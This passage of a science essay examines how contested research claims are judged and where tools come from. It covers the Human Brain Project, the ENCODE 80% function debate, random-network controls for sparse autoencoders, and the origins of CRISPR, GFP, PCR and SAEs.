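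The panel judges the project very favourably, saying that it transformed several fields of research and exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS. In Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion*, Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director, credits it with a "pioneering role for digital brain research".

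Frégnac praised the atlases and some of the simulations, but he was disappointed to find that the main ideas of brain science had hardly changed. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he told Scientific American. Fred Wolf, a theorist who left after signing the open letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and didn't see one.

These judgements conflict less than they seem, because they are based on different goals for the project. Pipa and colleagues describe its goal as building a computing infrastructure for neuroscientists. Frégnac judges it against the proposal that won the contest, and he notes that the 2012 contract had already moved the emphasis towards databases and computing. The project largely did what it had contracted to do, but not what Markram had promised in public. The user figures are better evidence that researchers found EBRAINS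 useful than that they learned anything about the brain from it.

### Management and the scientific idea

The evidence of bad management is strong and includes the laboratories that left, the open letter, the committee's findings and further leadership changes between 2016 and 2020. Frégnac adds that the project initially created 52 well-paid administrative posts and set aside €70 million to €80 million for administration, as much as for all its theoretical neuroscience. Reviewers and objectives kept changing, so nobody could track its progress with the same measures from beginning to end. Frégnac recommends more modest plans for future flagships, with medium-sized teams working on a few hard problems.

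Better management might not have saved the simulation, though. The graphene flagship ran under the same European scheme and, by its own final report, delivered 60% to 70% of its promised applications. Frégnac thinks it did well mainly because it was an industrial technology project from the start. But graphene had different managers as well as an easier target, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the two.

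Blue Brain is a better comparison because it had the same founder and idea, but stayed at one institution and avoided the dispute in Brussels. Markram says in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that the Swiss government gave him 330 million Swiss francs and that about 1,100 people worked on the project. It ended in 2024, after almost twenty years. The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* gives the final goal as a model of a whole mouse brain, based on what researchers "know and can infer today". In 2006 Markram expected a cellular model of an entire brain in about ten years and a human one soon afterwards, though he allowed for an error of a decade or two. So the simulation fell well behind schedule even without the Human Brain Project's quarrels.

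The successors of Markram's team at the Human Brain Project gave up the original aim. In their closing plan, which Frégnac quotes, they call a complete copy of the brain unachievable and of doubtful practical value. They favour "digital twins" built for a purpose. One such model combines scans of a person with epilepsy with simplified equations for each brain region, and a trial with 356 patients in 11 French hospitals is testing whether it helps surgeons find where seizures start. The method leaves out nearly all the detail that Blue Brain collected. Its basic concept dates from 2008, before the Human Brain Project existed, and was intended to reveal the brain's large-scale organisation by simplifying the microscopic detail.

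Neither project has refuted Boyden's version of the idea, which is to measure a brain's molecules, wiring and activity before simulating it. Nobody has yet done this for a whole brain, and Markram's team had to infer most of its model's connections and synapse strengths. Two decades of Blue Brain are therefore evidence against Markram's belief that a model could start from sparse data and soon grow into a brain, but weaker evidence about how much a model of a fully measured brain would explain. Artificial neural networks are more discouraging on that point, because they remain hard to explain even though every part of them is known.

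Markram's data and software are still in use now that Blue Brain has ended. The Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* lists more than 5,000 traced neurons, over 100,000 electrical recordings and 260 public software collections, which other scientists can use to study their own questions. Markram has set up a foundation, the Open Brain Institute, to give away the methods for building brain models. Boyden would start by simulating the worm *C. elegans* and the larval zebrafish, whose brains are small enough for researchers to measure and simulate the same animal.

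## ENCODE and the meaning of a functional label

Markram's team could compare its simulated cortex with recordings from real rats. Labels are harder to check, because nobody can say whether a label is right until people agree on what it means. Biologists faced this problem in September 2012, when the ENCODE project (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements) announced that 80% of the human genome had a biochemical function. Critics replied that most of the genome was junk, and much of the argument that followed was about what "function" meant.

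### What ENCODE measured

The US National Human Genome Research Institute launched ENCODE in 2003 to find every functional element in the newly finished human sequence. A pilot phase covered 1% of the genome, and in 2007 the project moved on to the rest. When the results were released, National Geographic's *ENCODE* reported that 442 scientists had run 24 types of experiment on 147 types of cell.

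Most of these experiments, or assays, detect signs of activity along the DNA. Cells copy stretches of DNA into RNA, so researchers collected the RNA, sequenced it and traced it to its source in the genome. They also mapped where transcription factors, proteins that help switch genes on or off, attach to the DNA. They fixed the proteins in place, pulled one kind out with an antibody and sequenced the DNA that came with it. Other assays show how the cell packs its DNA. Cells attach chemical tags to the histones that DNA winds around, and some tags are typical of active regions and others of silent ones. An enzyme called DNase I cuts DNA most easily where the packing is loose, so its cuts reveal regions that other proteins can reach.

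The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, counted a segment of DNA as functional if it coded for a defined product, such as a protein, or gave a reproducible signal in one of these assays, even if only in one type of cell.

| Evidence | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any ENCODE element | 80.4% |
| RNA copied from the DNA | 62% |
| Tagged histones | 56.1% |
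| Any element except RNA and broad regions of tagged histones | 44.2% |
| Loosely packed DNA or a bound transcription factor | 19.4% |
| Precise sites where a protein seems to touch the DNA | 8.5% |

The 80% figure therefore depended mostly on the least specific evidence. Ewan Birney, who coordinated the analysis, explained in a blog post why the figure shouldn't have surprised anyone (*encode my own thoughts*, 2012). Genes take up about 60% of the genome if one includes the long stretches that cells copy into RNA and then cut out, so the RNA assays alone were bound to cover most of that. When Birney counted only the precise binding sites and the parts of genes that remain in the finished RNA, he got 9%. ENCODE had probably found no more than half of the binding sites, so he doubled the 9% and rounded it up to 20%.

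Birney had wanted to publicise both numbers, with 20% as a conservative minimum. The project chose 80% because it included every experiment and because people would have lost patience with an explanation of two percentages. He maintained that the figure was accurate as defined, but most people who heard it didn't know the definition. The New York Times wrote that at least 80% of the supposed junk was "active and needed". In a second post, *Response on ENCODE reaction* (2012), Birney conceded that different terminology could have avoided the confusion.

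The smaller number would have received much less news coverage. A reader of the second post pointed out that David Comings had suggested in a 1972 paper, one of the early ones on junk DNA, that cells actively use about 20% of the genome.

### One stretch of DNA, three answers

Biologists use "function" in at least three senses. In the loosest sense, DNA is functional if something measurable happens there. In a stricter sense, it must have a causal role, contributing to something a larger system does. The strictest sense is selected function, an effect that helped an organism's ancestors survive or reproduce and so explains why the DNA is still there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

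An invented example is a stretch of 500 bases in the middle of a gene, left there long ago by a piece of DNA that copied itself around the genome. Cells copy this stretch into RNA along with the rest of the gene. It also contains a sequence that a transcription factor binds in liver cells. ENCODE would count the stretch as functional on the basis of either the RNA or the binding alone.

Now suppose a researcher deletes it from liver cells and the gene's output falls by 3%. The stretch then has a causal role in setting that output, at least for someone who cares about a 3% difference. But the researcher also compares the stretch across many people and related species, and finds that it has collected mutations as fast as DNA that does nothing. Natural selection evidently isn't preserving it, so it has no selected function. Whether the stretch is functional depends on the definition, even though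 all the measurements are correct. ENCODE would have counted it as functional even if the deletion had changed nothing.

Binding sites easily arise by chance. Transcription factors usually recognise a sequence of six to ten bases, and a given six-base sequence appears by chance about once every 4⁶ = 4,096 bases, or about 730,000 times in three billion random bases. Experiments usually find a given factor at only thousands of places, and *A Transcription Factor-Centric View of Transcription Regulation* concludes that very few binding sites regulate anything in a living organism.

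### Junk, selection and lungfish

Dan Graur and colleagues published the angriest criticism of ENCODE in 2013, and Ford Doolittle published another that year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The ENCODE Project and the ENCODE Controversy*, both argued that when biologists call DNA functional, they mean that it has a selected function, and that they study causal roles only as clues to it. On this view, ENCODE used a weaker definition, then let people conclude that the idea of junk DNA was finished, a conclusion that required the selected-function definition. Graur's team also accused the project of a logical error, assuming that because functional DNA is often copied into RNA, any DNA that is copied must be functional.

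The critics' best evidence came from evolution. If a stretch of DNA matters, many mutations in it are harmful and selection removes them, so the sequence changes more slowly than it otherwise would. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues compared the human genome with those of other mammals, looking for regions with fewer insertions and deletions than chance would produce. They estimated that selection preserves 8.2% of the human genome. According to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, estimates from such studies range from 3% to 15%. Even if the highest estimate is right, ENCODE's total implies that at least 65% of the genome has a function that mutations can't damage, which Graur and colleagues thought absurd.

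Doolittle proposed a thought experiment in which biologists run ENCODE's assays on humans, pufferfish and lungfish. The pufferfish has about an eighth as much DNA as a person, and some lungfish have dozens of times as much as a person. If the assays found similar numbers of functional elements in all three, the lungfish would have an enormous amount of DNA without a function. If the number rose with the size of the genome, a lungfish would have dozens of times as many functional elements as a person, and it would be more sensible to doubt the assays. Most of the extra DNA is more likely there because some sequences are good at copying themselves. *On causal roles and selected effects* (Doolittle and Brunet, 2017) attributes about half of the human genome to such sequences, which have functions "but for themselves, not for us".

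Estimates based on evolution have weaknesses too. Comparing people with mice, for instance, misses DNA that became important only in our lineage. ENCODE's researchers found that, in 104 million bases unique to primates, variants inside ENCODE elements tended to be rarer than variants outside them, as expected if selection were removing some. This is good evidence that some of the elements matter, but it doesn't show how many. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, argue that the estimates are also circular, because conservation is measured against old self-copying sequences that are assumed to have no function. They add that regulatory DNA can change more freely than genes for proteins. These points might justify a figure above 15%, but they don't come close to justifying 80%.

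Pierre-Luc Germain and colleagues offered a different defence in 2014. They accepted that ENCODE didn't measure selected function, but argued that it didn't need to, because medical researchers want to know whether changing a piece of DNA affects a disease, whatever its evolutionary history. Birney similarly argued that some DNA must influence the shape of noses, even though that shape may not matter to selection. This is a convincing case for caring about causal roles, but it doesn't justify the 80% figure, because most of ENCODE's assays didn't test causal roles. They recorded that a cell had copied or bound a piece of DNA, without checking whether anything would change if it hadn't. There were exceptions, such as a study in which Whitfield and colleagues mutated binding sites and measured the effect on nearby genes.

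In 2014, Manolis Kellis and other leading members of ENCODE replied to the critics that evolutionary, genetic and biochemical evidence each had limits and that biologists should combine all three. They did not repeat the 80% figure or offer another, writing that the open collection of data mattered far more than any interim estimate. Others have tried to calculate a percentage from combined evidence. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* treats function as a hidden cause of 22 kinds of evidence. It classes 33.3% of the genome as functional at a probability cutoff of one half, and a stricter cutoff would give a smaller percentage.

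### What the assays report on random DNA

In 2013 the computational biologist Sean Eddy proposed putting a few million bases of random DNA into human cells and running ENCODE's assays on it. Random DNA has no evolutionary history, so it can't have a selected function, and any activity detected in it would show what the assays pick up in DNA without such a function. Eddy also complained that ENCODE had been designed as a map and only later presented as a test of whether junk DNA exists. Such a test needs a control like the random DNA, although a map can be useful without one.

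ENCODE's quality checks kept the signals that reappeared when a laboratory repeated the experiment. This guards against measurement error but doesn't establish function. Birney himself stressed that an event can be perfectly reproducible and still make no difference to evolution, and he wanted people to call such events "biologically neutral" instead of noise.

Suppose a share s of the genome is functional and always gives a signal, while the rest behaves like random DNA, which gives a signal with probability n. The share of the genome that gives a signal is then

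s + (1 − s) × n

A score of 80% could come from a genome that is 80% functional, if n is zero, or from one that is only 20% functional, if n is 75%. Nobody knew n in 2012, so the assays alone couldn't distinguish these cases.

Biologists have since run several similar experiments. In one, published in 2013, Michael White and colleagues attached short sequences, some of them scrambled, to a reporter gene in mouse retinas. The Finch and Pea's *This is how ENCODE members speak to other scientists* mentions that, in White's experience, many completely random sequences are not inert. In the bacterium *E. coli*, about 10% of short random sequences can switch on a neighbouring gene, according to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*. In fly embryos, random sequences readily switch on a neighbouring gene in the middle and late stages of development but rarely in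 the early ones, so n depends on the cell as well as the assay.

The experiment closest to Eddy's proposal gave a result he might not have expected. In *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024) built a reversed copy of a human gene and its surroundings, 101,000 bases in all. The reversed DNA has the same composition and similar repeats, but any instructions in it are gone. Yeast cells copied it into RNA along much of its length, while mouse stem cells produced almost no RNA from it and packed it away with repressive histone marks. So a mammal's cells don't simply copy any DNA they contain, which makes the RNA part of ENCODE's evidence more interesting than its critics allowed. But the experiment used only one human region and one type of mouse cell. ENCODE also mapped repressive histone marks, so a silent stretch could still have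 counted towards the 80%.

Ishika Luthra and colleagues, also in 2024, found that yeast copied into RNA more than 99% of the bases in DNA that had not evolved in yeast. For human cells they used a computer model, which predicted that the chromatin marks of regulatory DNA would be common in random sequences too. Very strong activity was rare in both cases, which suggests that biologists should pay more attention to a signal's strength than to its presence. The human result is a prediction, so for RNA in mammals the mouse measurement deserves more weight. Neither study ran ENCODE's full range of assays in many types of human cell, and n for the 80% figure remains unknown.

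### Features in a network that has learned nothing

AI researchers can run the same kind of control much more easily, by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the ordinary models and on several randomised versions. In one version, they redrew every weight at random, keeping only the average and spread of the originals.

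They then sampled 100 dictionary items from each SAE and had another language model label them. To score a label, they marked some words in passages and asked the language model whether the marked words had activated the item. A score of 0.5 on this test is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where the researchers replaced each word with fresh random noise every time it appeared. This suggests that the structure comes from the text and doesn't require training. Even a random network gives each word its own consistent pattern of activity, which an SAE can find.

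Some of the labels look like entries in a real catalogue. One item from a random network responded to the word "small", and its label, about adjectives of size, was nearly right. Another responded to "Stark", as in Tony Stark and the town of Starkville, and its label described people or entities with authority over something.

The trained models differed from the random ones in ways the average score didn't reflect. Deeper in a trained network, items responded to a wider variety of words, and some of these broad items still had accurate labels. In the random networks, items mostly responded to one word or a few at every depth. Heap and colleagues therefore claim that a high average score is poor evidence that SAEs have found something learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The first version of their paper had a bolder title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized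 Transformers*.

Earlier studies seemed to show the opposite. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found that label scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones. Heap's team also saw a gap in its smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. Heap's team suggests that language is different because any one concept is rare in text, so the sparse patterns an SAE is trained to find already correspond to meaning. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare. If so, researchers most need a random control when the input already resembles what they hope to find.

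Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE learns a direction for each dictionary item and a rule for when the item is active. Their baselines set one of these at random, then fixed it or restricted how it could change. The baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on all four standard tests when trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 dictionary items.

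| Test | Partly random SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the network's activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting chosen concepts with a few items | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is less damning than it looks, because the baselines could still learn a lot. In one, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the direction could still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that starting point. That partial match may be raising the baselines' scores. Even so, the tests barely distinguish an SAE that was free to learn the right directions from one that wasn't.

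The team's other experiment is more worrying, because it had a known answer. The researchers generated artificial activity from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of items and the correct level of activity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The artificial features were unrelated random directions, so real ones may be easier or harder to find. But the result shows that an SAE can reproduce activity well without finding most of the features behind it.

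### A useful catalogue with a bad headline

Biologists use ENCODE's data heavily, and the dispute over the 80% has hardly affected this. The project's third phase produced a registry of nearly a million stretches of human DNA that may regulate genes, and more than 300,000 in the mouse. *Perspectives on ENCODE* calls them "candidate" elements that "may serve functional roles". This returned to the caution of *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)*, which was written before the 2012 announcement and also promised annotations of candidates. The definition also became stricter, as *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* requires a biochemical activity to have a mechanistic role in regulating genes or the genome.

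The data are particularly helpful for following up genome-wide association studies, because most of the sites these studies link to disease lie outside protein-coding genes. Suppose a geneticist has 100 variants scattered at random across the genome and wants to know which to test first. About 80 would lie in DNA that ENCODE called functional in 2012, so the label eliminates only 20. But in any one cell type, DNase I detects loosely packed DNA in only about 1% of the genome. If the geneticist knows which cells the disease affects, that measurement leaves about one variant to test.

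ENCODE's researchers found that disease variants cluster in such regions. Birney was so surprised that he first suspected a mistake in the analysis. Variants linked to Crohn's disease, for example, were concentrated in regions active in a type of immune cell already known to be involved in the disease. *Genetic effects of sequence-conserved enhancer-like elements on human complex traits* reports that biochemical maps and evolutionary comparisons can both help geneticists choose which variants to investigate.

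The geneticist in this example can use information about which assay gave a signal, in which cells and how strongly, but doesn't need to know what fraction of the genome is functional. The 80% figure omits those details. A catalogue of a network's features could be useful in the same way if each entry recorded what activates the feature, what changes when someone suppresses it, and how a random network scores on the same test.

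## Where transformative biological tools came from

Governments planned the genome project, the BRAIN Initiative and ENCODE, but several of the tools biologists use most came from people who were studying something else. If important tools usually come about that way, a funder who wants better instruments should perhaps pay for research on other questions and wait, though waiting would waste time if engineers can build the instruments to order.

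Where a tool came from depends on which stage of its history one looks at. Researchers first have to find the natural part or principle that the tool relies on, and then engineer it to work outside its original setting. Finally, the tool has to spread, so other laboratories must be able to get it and find it easy enough to use.

### From a salt marsh to a gene editor

CRISPR, the best-known method for editing genes, began with a microbe from the salt marshes near Alicante in Spain. Francisco Mojica started a doctorate there in 1989, in a laboratory that had found that salt seemed to affect how certain enzymes cut the microbe's DNA. In the first DNA fragment he examined, Mojica saw a sequence of about 30 bases repeated many times, separated by stretches of about 36 other bases, now called spacers (Lander, 2016, *The Heroes of CRISPR*).

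Japanese researchers had reported similar repeats in the gut bacterium *E. coli* in 1987 but attached little importance to them. Mojica reasoned that anything shared by such distantly related microbes must do something important, and he spent a decade trying to find out what. Other scientists guessed, with little evidence, that the repeats controlled genes or helped repair DNA.

In August 2003 Mojica compared the spacers with all known DNA sequences. He had tried this before without success, but the public databases had grown since. One spacer from *E. coli* matched a virus that infects many strains of the species but not the strain with that spacer. By the end of the week he had checked 4,500 spacers. Only 88 resembled anything known, but two thirds of those matched viruses or other invading DNA. He concluded that microbes keep pieces of past invaders' DNA so they can recognise them again.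 Four journals rejected the paper before a fifth published it in 2005.

The experimental proof came from a food company. Philippe Horvath worked for a firm, later part of Denmark's Danisco, that made bacterial cultures for yoghurt and cheese, which viruses often infected. In 2007, he and his colleagues reported that bacteria that survived exposure to two viruses had acquired new spacers matching the viruses' DNA. Survivors with several new spacers were more resistant. A few viruses could still infect the resistant bacteria because a single base had changed in the matching viral sequence. The bacteria also needed a gene called *cas9* to resist the viruses.

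Over the next five years, several laboratories worked out how the defence works. The microbe copies each spacer into a short piece of RNA, which guides the Cas9 protein to cut matching DNA. In 2012 two groups, one under Virginijus Siksnys and the other under Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna, showed in a test tube that they could choose where Cas9 cuts by designing the RNA that guides it. Charpentier and Doudna also joined the two RNAs that Cas9 needs into one.

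Siksnys's group found that 20 matching bases were enough. Older DNA-cutting enzymes mostly recognise four to eight, according to *Cut-and-Paste of DNA Using an Artificial Restriction DNA Cutter*. By chance, a given eight-base sequence appears about 46,000 times in three billion bases, and a given 20-base sequence once in about a trillion. Researchers could therefore hope to target a single place in the human genome, although real genomes contain repeats and Cas9 tolerates some mismatches.

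Other scientists had wanted such a tool for years. In the mid-1990s they learned that attempts to change a cell's DNA are much more likely to succeed where the DNA has been cut. So they engineered proteins that cut at chosen sites, first zinc-finger nucleases and then TALENs. Both worked, but ASBMB's *From bacterial immunity to scientific revolution* notes that they were difficult to engineer, and every new target required a new protein. CRISPR can be redirected by changing only a piece of RNA.

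Feng Zhang, of the Broad Institute, had adapted the TALEN approach for mammalian cells and was looking for something better when he heard a talk about CRISPR in February 2011. His first version for human cells had a modest effect. Cas9 clumped in one part of the nucleus, so he switched to the Cas9 of another bacterium, and he tried several forms of one of the RNAs until he found one that was stable in human cells. His paper and a similar one from George Church's group appeared in January 2013. Over the next three years, the non-profit Addgene received more than 25,000 requests for Zhang's materials.

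The engineers who were trying to build a gene editor did not discover CRISPR, but their work taught them what to do with it. Curiosity was only part of what led to the discovery. Horvath had a practical problem, and one of the groups that independently reached Mojica's conclusion was tracing possible biological weapons for the French Ministry of Defence. Mojica's own discovery depended on databases that other people had filled with sequences, often without a hypothesis.

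Lander isn't a neutral historian, because when he wrote his article he directed the Broad Institute, which was in a patent dispute with the University of California, Doudna's employer. Genotopia's *A Whig History of CRISPR* asks whether the article promotes a self-interested version of events. The dispute was about editing eukaryotic cells, which include human cells, so it gives less reason to doubt his account of CRISPR's earlier history.

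### Jellyfish, hot springs and resistant bacteria

In 1960 Osamu Shimomura went to Princeton to find out how a jellyfish makes light. The protein he purified glowed blue, but the jellyfish glows green. While trying to explain the difference, he and his colleagues found a second protein, which absorbs energy from the first and emits green light. They had no plan to use this green fluorescent protein (GFP) as a label.

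Douglas Prasher published the sequence of the GFP gene in 1992. Many experts thought that GFP needed an enzyme found only in the jellyfish, which would have made the gene useless in other animals. Martin Chalfie put it into *E. coli* anyway, and the bacteria glowed. His group then used it to light up touch neurons in living worms. Roger Tsien showed that the protein needs only oxygen to become fluorescent, and altered it to produce other colours and a brighter glow. Biologists can attach GFP to almost any protein and watch where it goes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The green fluorescent protein* (2008) suggests that without Shimomura's work these uses of GFP might have come decades later, which is plausible but impossible to check.

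Thomas Brock wanted to know how microbes live outside the laboratory and how temperature affects photosynthesis. *Story of Polymerase Chain Reaction Begins in Yellowstone* explains that hot springs suited him because they offer a range of stable temperatures. In one spring, he and a student, Hudson Freeze, found a bacterium that grows best at temperatures that kill most life. Brock and Freeze (1969), in *Thermus aquaticus gen. n. and sp. n., a Nonsporulating Extreme Thermophile*, recommend 70 to 75°C for growing it. Its DNA-copying enzyme, Taq polymerase, survives even greater heat. Brock told UW-Madison CALS that "everything fell out of" his search for a simple system to study.

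Restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular short sequences, came from a puzzle about viruses. According to *Looking Back*, Salvador Luria and Giuseppe Bertani observed in 1952 that viruses grown in one strain of *E. coli* infected another strain poorly. In the early 1960s Werner Arber proposed that bacteria cut up foreign DNA and protect their own with chemical marks. Hamilton Smith was studying how cells recombine DNA when he found the kind of enzyme that made gene cloning possible. He had given bacteria viral DNA and couldn't recover it. Suspecting that an enzyme was breaking it down, he mixed an extract of the bacteria with viral DNA and with the bacteria's own DNA. The solution of viral DNA became thinner, as it would if something were cutting the long molecules, but the solution of bacterial DNA did not.

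After Daniel Nathans used Smith's enzyme to map the genome of a tumour virus, biologists wanted enzymes that cut at other sequences. Rich Roberts's laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor led a deliberate search for them and distributed what it found. *Type II restriction endonucleases* (Pingoud, Wilson and Wende, 2014) reports that by 1978 biologists knew about 150 such enzymes, which between them recognised 50 different sequences. So once someone has found one useful part, even by luck, a planned search can find many more.

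### Tools that people set out to build

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. Kary Mullis invented it in 1983 at Cetus, a California biotechnology company, while trying to design a better way to read a single base in a person's DNA. Heat separates the two strands, short primers attach on either side of the stretch as the DNA cools, and a polymerase copies what lies between them. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion (2³⁰).

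All the ingredients of PCR already existed. Cetus first used a polymerase from *E. coli* that stopped working whenever the mixture was heated, so someone had to add more in each cycle. The company's scientists replaced it with a polymerase that other biochemists had purified from Brock's bacterium in 1976. A machine could then run all the cycles unattended.

Winfried Denk, James Strickler and Watt Webb built the two-photon microscope at Cornell University in 1990. An ordinary fluorescence microscope lights up everything in the beam's path, and tissue scatters the glow, so the deeper parts of a brain look blurred. In the Cornell design, a molecule glows only if it absorbs two low-energy photons at almost the same time. The chance of this rises with the square of the light's intensity, so where the beam is a tenth as intense, the glow is a hundredth as strong. Nearly all the glow therefore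 comes from the focus, so the microscope can build a sharp picture by moving the focus through the tissue. Maria Göppert-Mayer had predicted this kind of absorption in 1931, in a thesis on quantum theory, long before there were lasers powerful enough to use it.

Calcium indicators are an example of planned improvement. Tsien joined two differently coloured relatives of GFP with a link that changes shape when it binds calcium, bringing them closer together so that energy passes between them more easily. Other researchers later made GCaMP, a simpler indicator with one fluorescent protein. At Janelia, the research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a team made hundreds of mutated versions and tested them in cultured rat neurons. The team stimulated the cells in the same way each time and kept the versions that responded best, which led to GCaMP6 in 2013. This work suited a planned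 programme because everyone agreed on what a better indicator was and the team could measure it repeatedly.

All of these projects relied on something that people had found for other reasons. In this small group of tools, the underlying discoveries came mostly from research on other questions, while the engineering was mostly directed at making the tool. This pattern is partly a result of how the stages are defined, because every invention uses earlier knowledge, and one can usually trace that knowledge back to research done only out of curiosity.

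### Working backwards from a problem

Boyden and Marblestone (2019), in *Architecting Discovery*, think engineers can plan more of the finding stage too. They advise inventors to collect many hypotheses that scientists would like to test and look for a missing ability that would help test all of them, rather than build whatever an individual colleague requests. Optogenetics, for example, helps answer any question about whether a certain type of cell causes a certain behaviour.

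The inventor then maps the possible solutions in what Boyden and Marblestone call a "tiling tree", repeatedly dividing them into those with some property and those without it. For example, energy sources can be renewable or not, and renewable sources can be solar or not. Filling in the non-solar renewable category may remind someone of the tides. They also suggest imagining the opposite of what everyone else is doing. Microscopists were trying to zoom in further, so Boyden's group made the specimen itself swell evenly, a method called expansion microscopy. Among the remaining options, Boyden and Marblestone favour simple ones, because complicated tools often fail in living tissue and are harder to share.

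They say optogenetics began this way. Its inventors considered which forms of energy could reach the brain, such as magnetic, mechanical and optical, and how to make chosen neurons respond to each. They knew from this plan what kind of part they needed, but the light-gated channels themselves came from algae. The inventors were also lucky that mammalian neurons already contain enough of a chemical the channels need. Otherwise, experimenters would have had to deliver it to the brain before every experiment, and fewer laboratories might have adopted the method.

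Boyden and Marblestone propose searching nature systematically for useful molecules, which would make this kind of lucky discovery easier to come by. Roberts's search for restriction enzymes is encouraging, though he knew what the enzymes did and how to detect them. It is less clear that anyone could have planned Mojica's discovery, since nobody who wanted to edit genes had reason to search a salt marsh for a microbial immune system. Boyden and Marblestone also concede that planning can come too early; no amount of money, for example, would have put a person on the moon in 1600.

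### The projects that led to no tool

Advocates of curiosity-driven research, like advocates of new instruments, tend to argue from lists of successes. *Evo-Inspired Engineering of Radical Phenotypes and Emergent Traits* (Babonis, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the value of curiosity-driven research with discoveries that won Nobel Prizes. Brock received the Golden Goose Award in 2013, which goes to research that seemed to have little practical use but brought "tremendous societal and economic benefit" (ISAAA, *Ohio State Alum Lauded for Helping Launch Biotech Industry, Genomics Revolution*, 2013). Because the award requires such a benefit, it excludes any microbiologist who studied another spring and found nothing useful.

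Whether curiosity-driven research is more likely than directed research to produce important tools depends on how many projects of each kind there were. Suppose 80 of 100 important tools began in curiosity-driven research. If 80% of all projects were curiosity-driven, each was no more likely to lead to a tool than a directed project, but if only half were, each was four times as likely. Sampat and Yaqub therefore treat serendipity as "a hypothesis, not a fact".

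*The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) comes closest to providing the missing count, because it covers nearly all the grants that NIH awarded from 1980 to 2007, whether or not anything came of them. Of 365,380 grants, 8.4% led directly to a patent and 31% produced research that a company's patent later cited. That second share was 35% for grants aimed at a disease and 30% for the rest. Li and colleagues found no clear advantage for basic or applied work on their other measures either. This is good evidence against strong claims for either side. But patents are a poor measure of research tools, and counting grants with at least one patent gives CRISPR no more weight than a minor device.

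*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) tracked 101 papers published from 1979 to 1983 that explicitly promised a new treatment or way to prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 had led to a randomised trial, five to a licensed product and only one to a product in extensive use. Findings reached human testing about eight times faster when an author worked in industry. That fits the idea that directed work matters most in engineering, although companies may also have picked the findings closest to clinical use.

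Research often strays from its stated subject. John van der Oost used part of a grant for another project to study CRISPR, and became the first to program it against a virus of his choice. In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to sort 1.25 million publications by subject and compared each with the NIH grant behind it. Even after they merged similar subjects, 58% of the publications covered at least one that the grant had not. Surprisingly, this was slightly more common when the grant had been awarded under a targeted call from NIH. But publishing a paper on a second disease is very different from inventing an instrument, and none of these studies counted tools.

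### The ancestry of sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), the interpretability tool that learns a dictionary of features, also began with a question about something else. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why, and suggested that the brain describes each scene using only a few active neurons out of many. They had a computer learn a dictionary of patterns φ from small patches of nature photographs. For a patch x, it had to make this sum as small as possible:

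|x − (α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)|² + λ(S(α₁) + S(α₂) + …)

The term before λ is the error in rebuilding the patch. S is a penalty that grows as a pattern is used more strongly, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The program learned patterns that looked like short edges at different places and angles, much like those the real neurons respond to most strongly, although nobody had programmed it to look for edges.

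This method is called sparse coding. To use it on a neural network, researchers replace the patch x with the network's activity. Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best α values for each patch, which is slow. Researchers deliberately engineered SAEs to avoid this search. An SAE is a small network trained to calculate the values in one step, so researchers can process billions of activity patterns. In 2022 and 2023 several groups, including Lee Sharkey's and one at Anthropic, used SAEs to try to separate features that share neurons. Laboratories have since released software and pretrained SAEs for others to use, so the tool has spread.

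The makers of SAEs borrowed a hypothesis, whereas the makers of CRISPR tools borrowed a mechanism that already worked. Cas9 cut DNA in bacteria, and Zhang could check whether it did so in human cells. Olshausen and Field's hypothesis was about vision, and interpretability researchers have to assume that something similar holds for a language model. Olshausen and Field could also compare their patterns with decades of recordings from animals. Even that agreement didn't establish that their hypothesis was right, because in 1997 Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained similar edges from a related but different principle. Janelia's engineers could check an indicator against an electrode, but SAE researchers have no independent recording of the right features for most of what a language model represents.

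## How grant reviewers and citations treat tools and description

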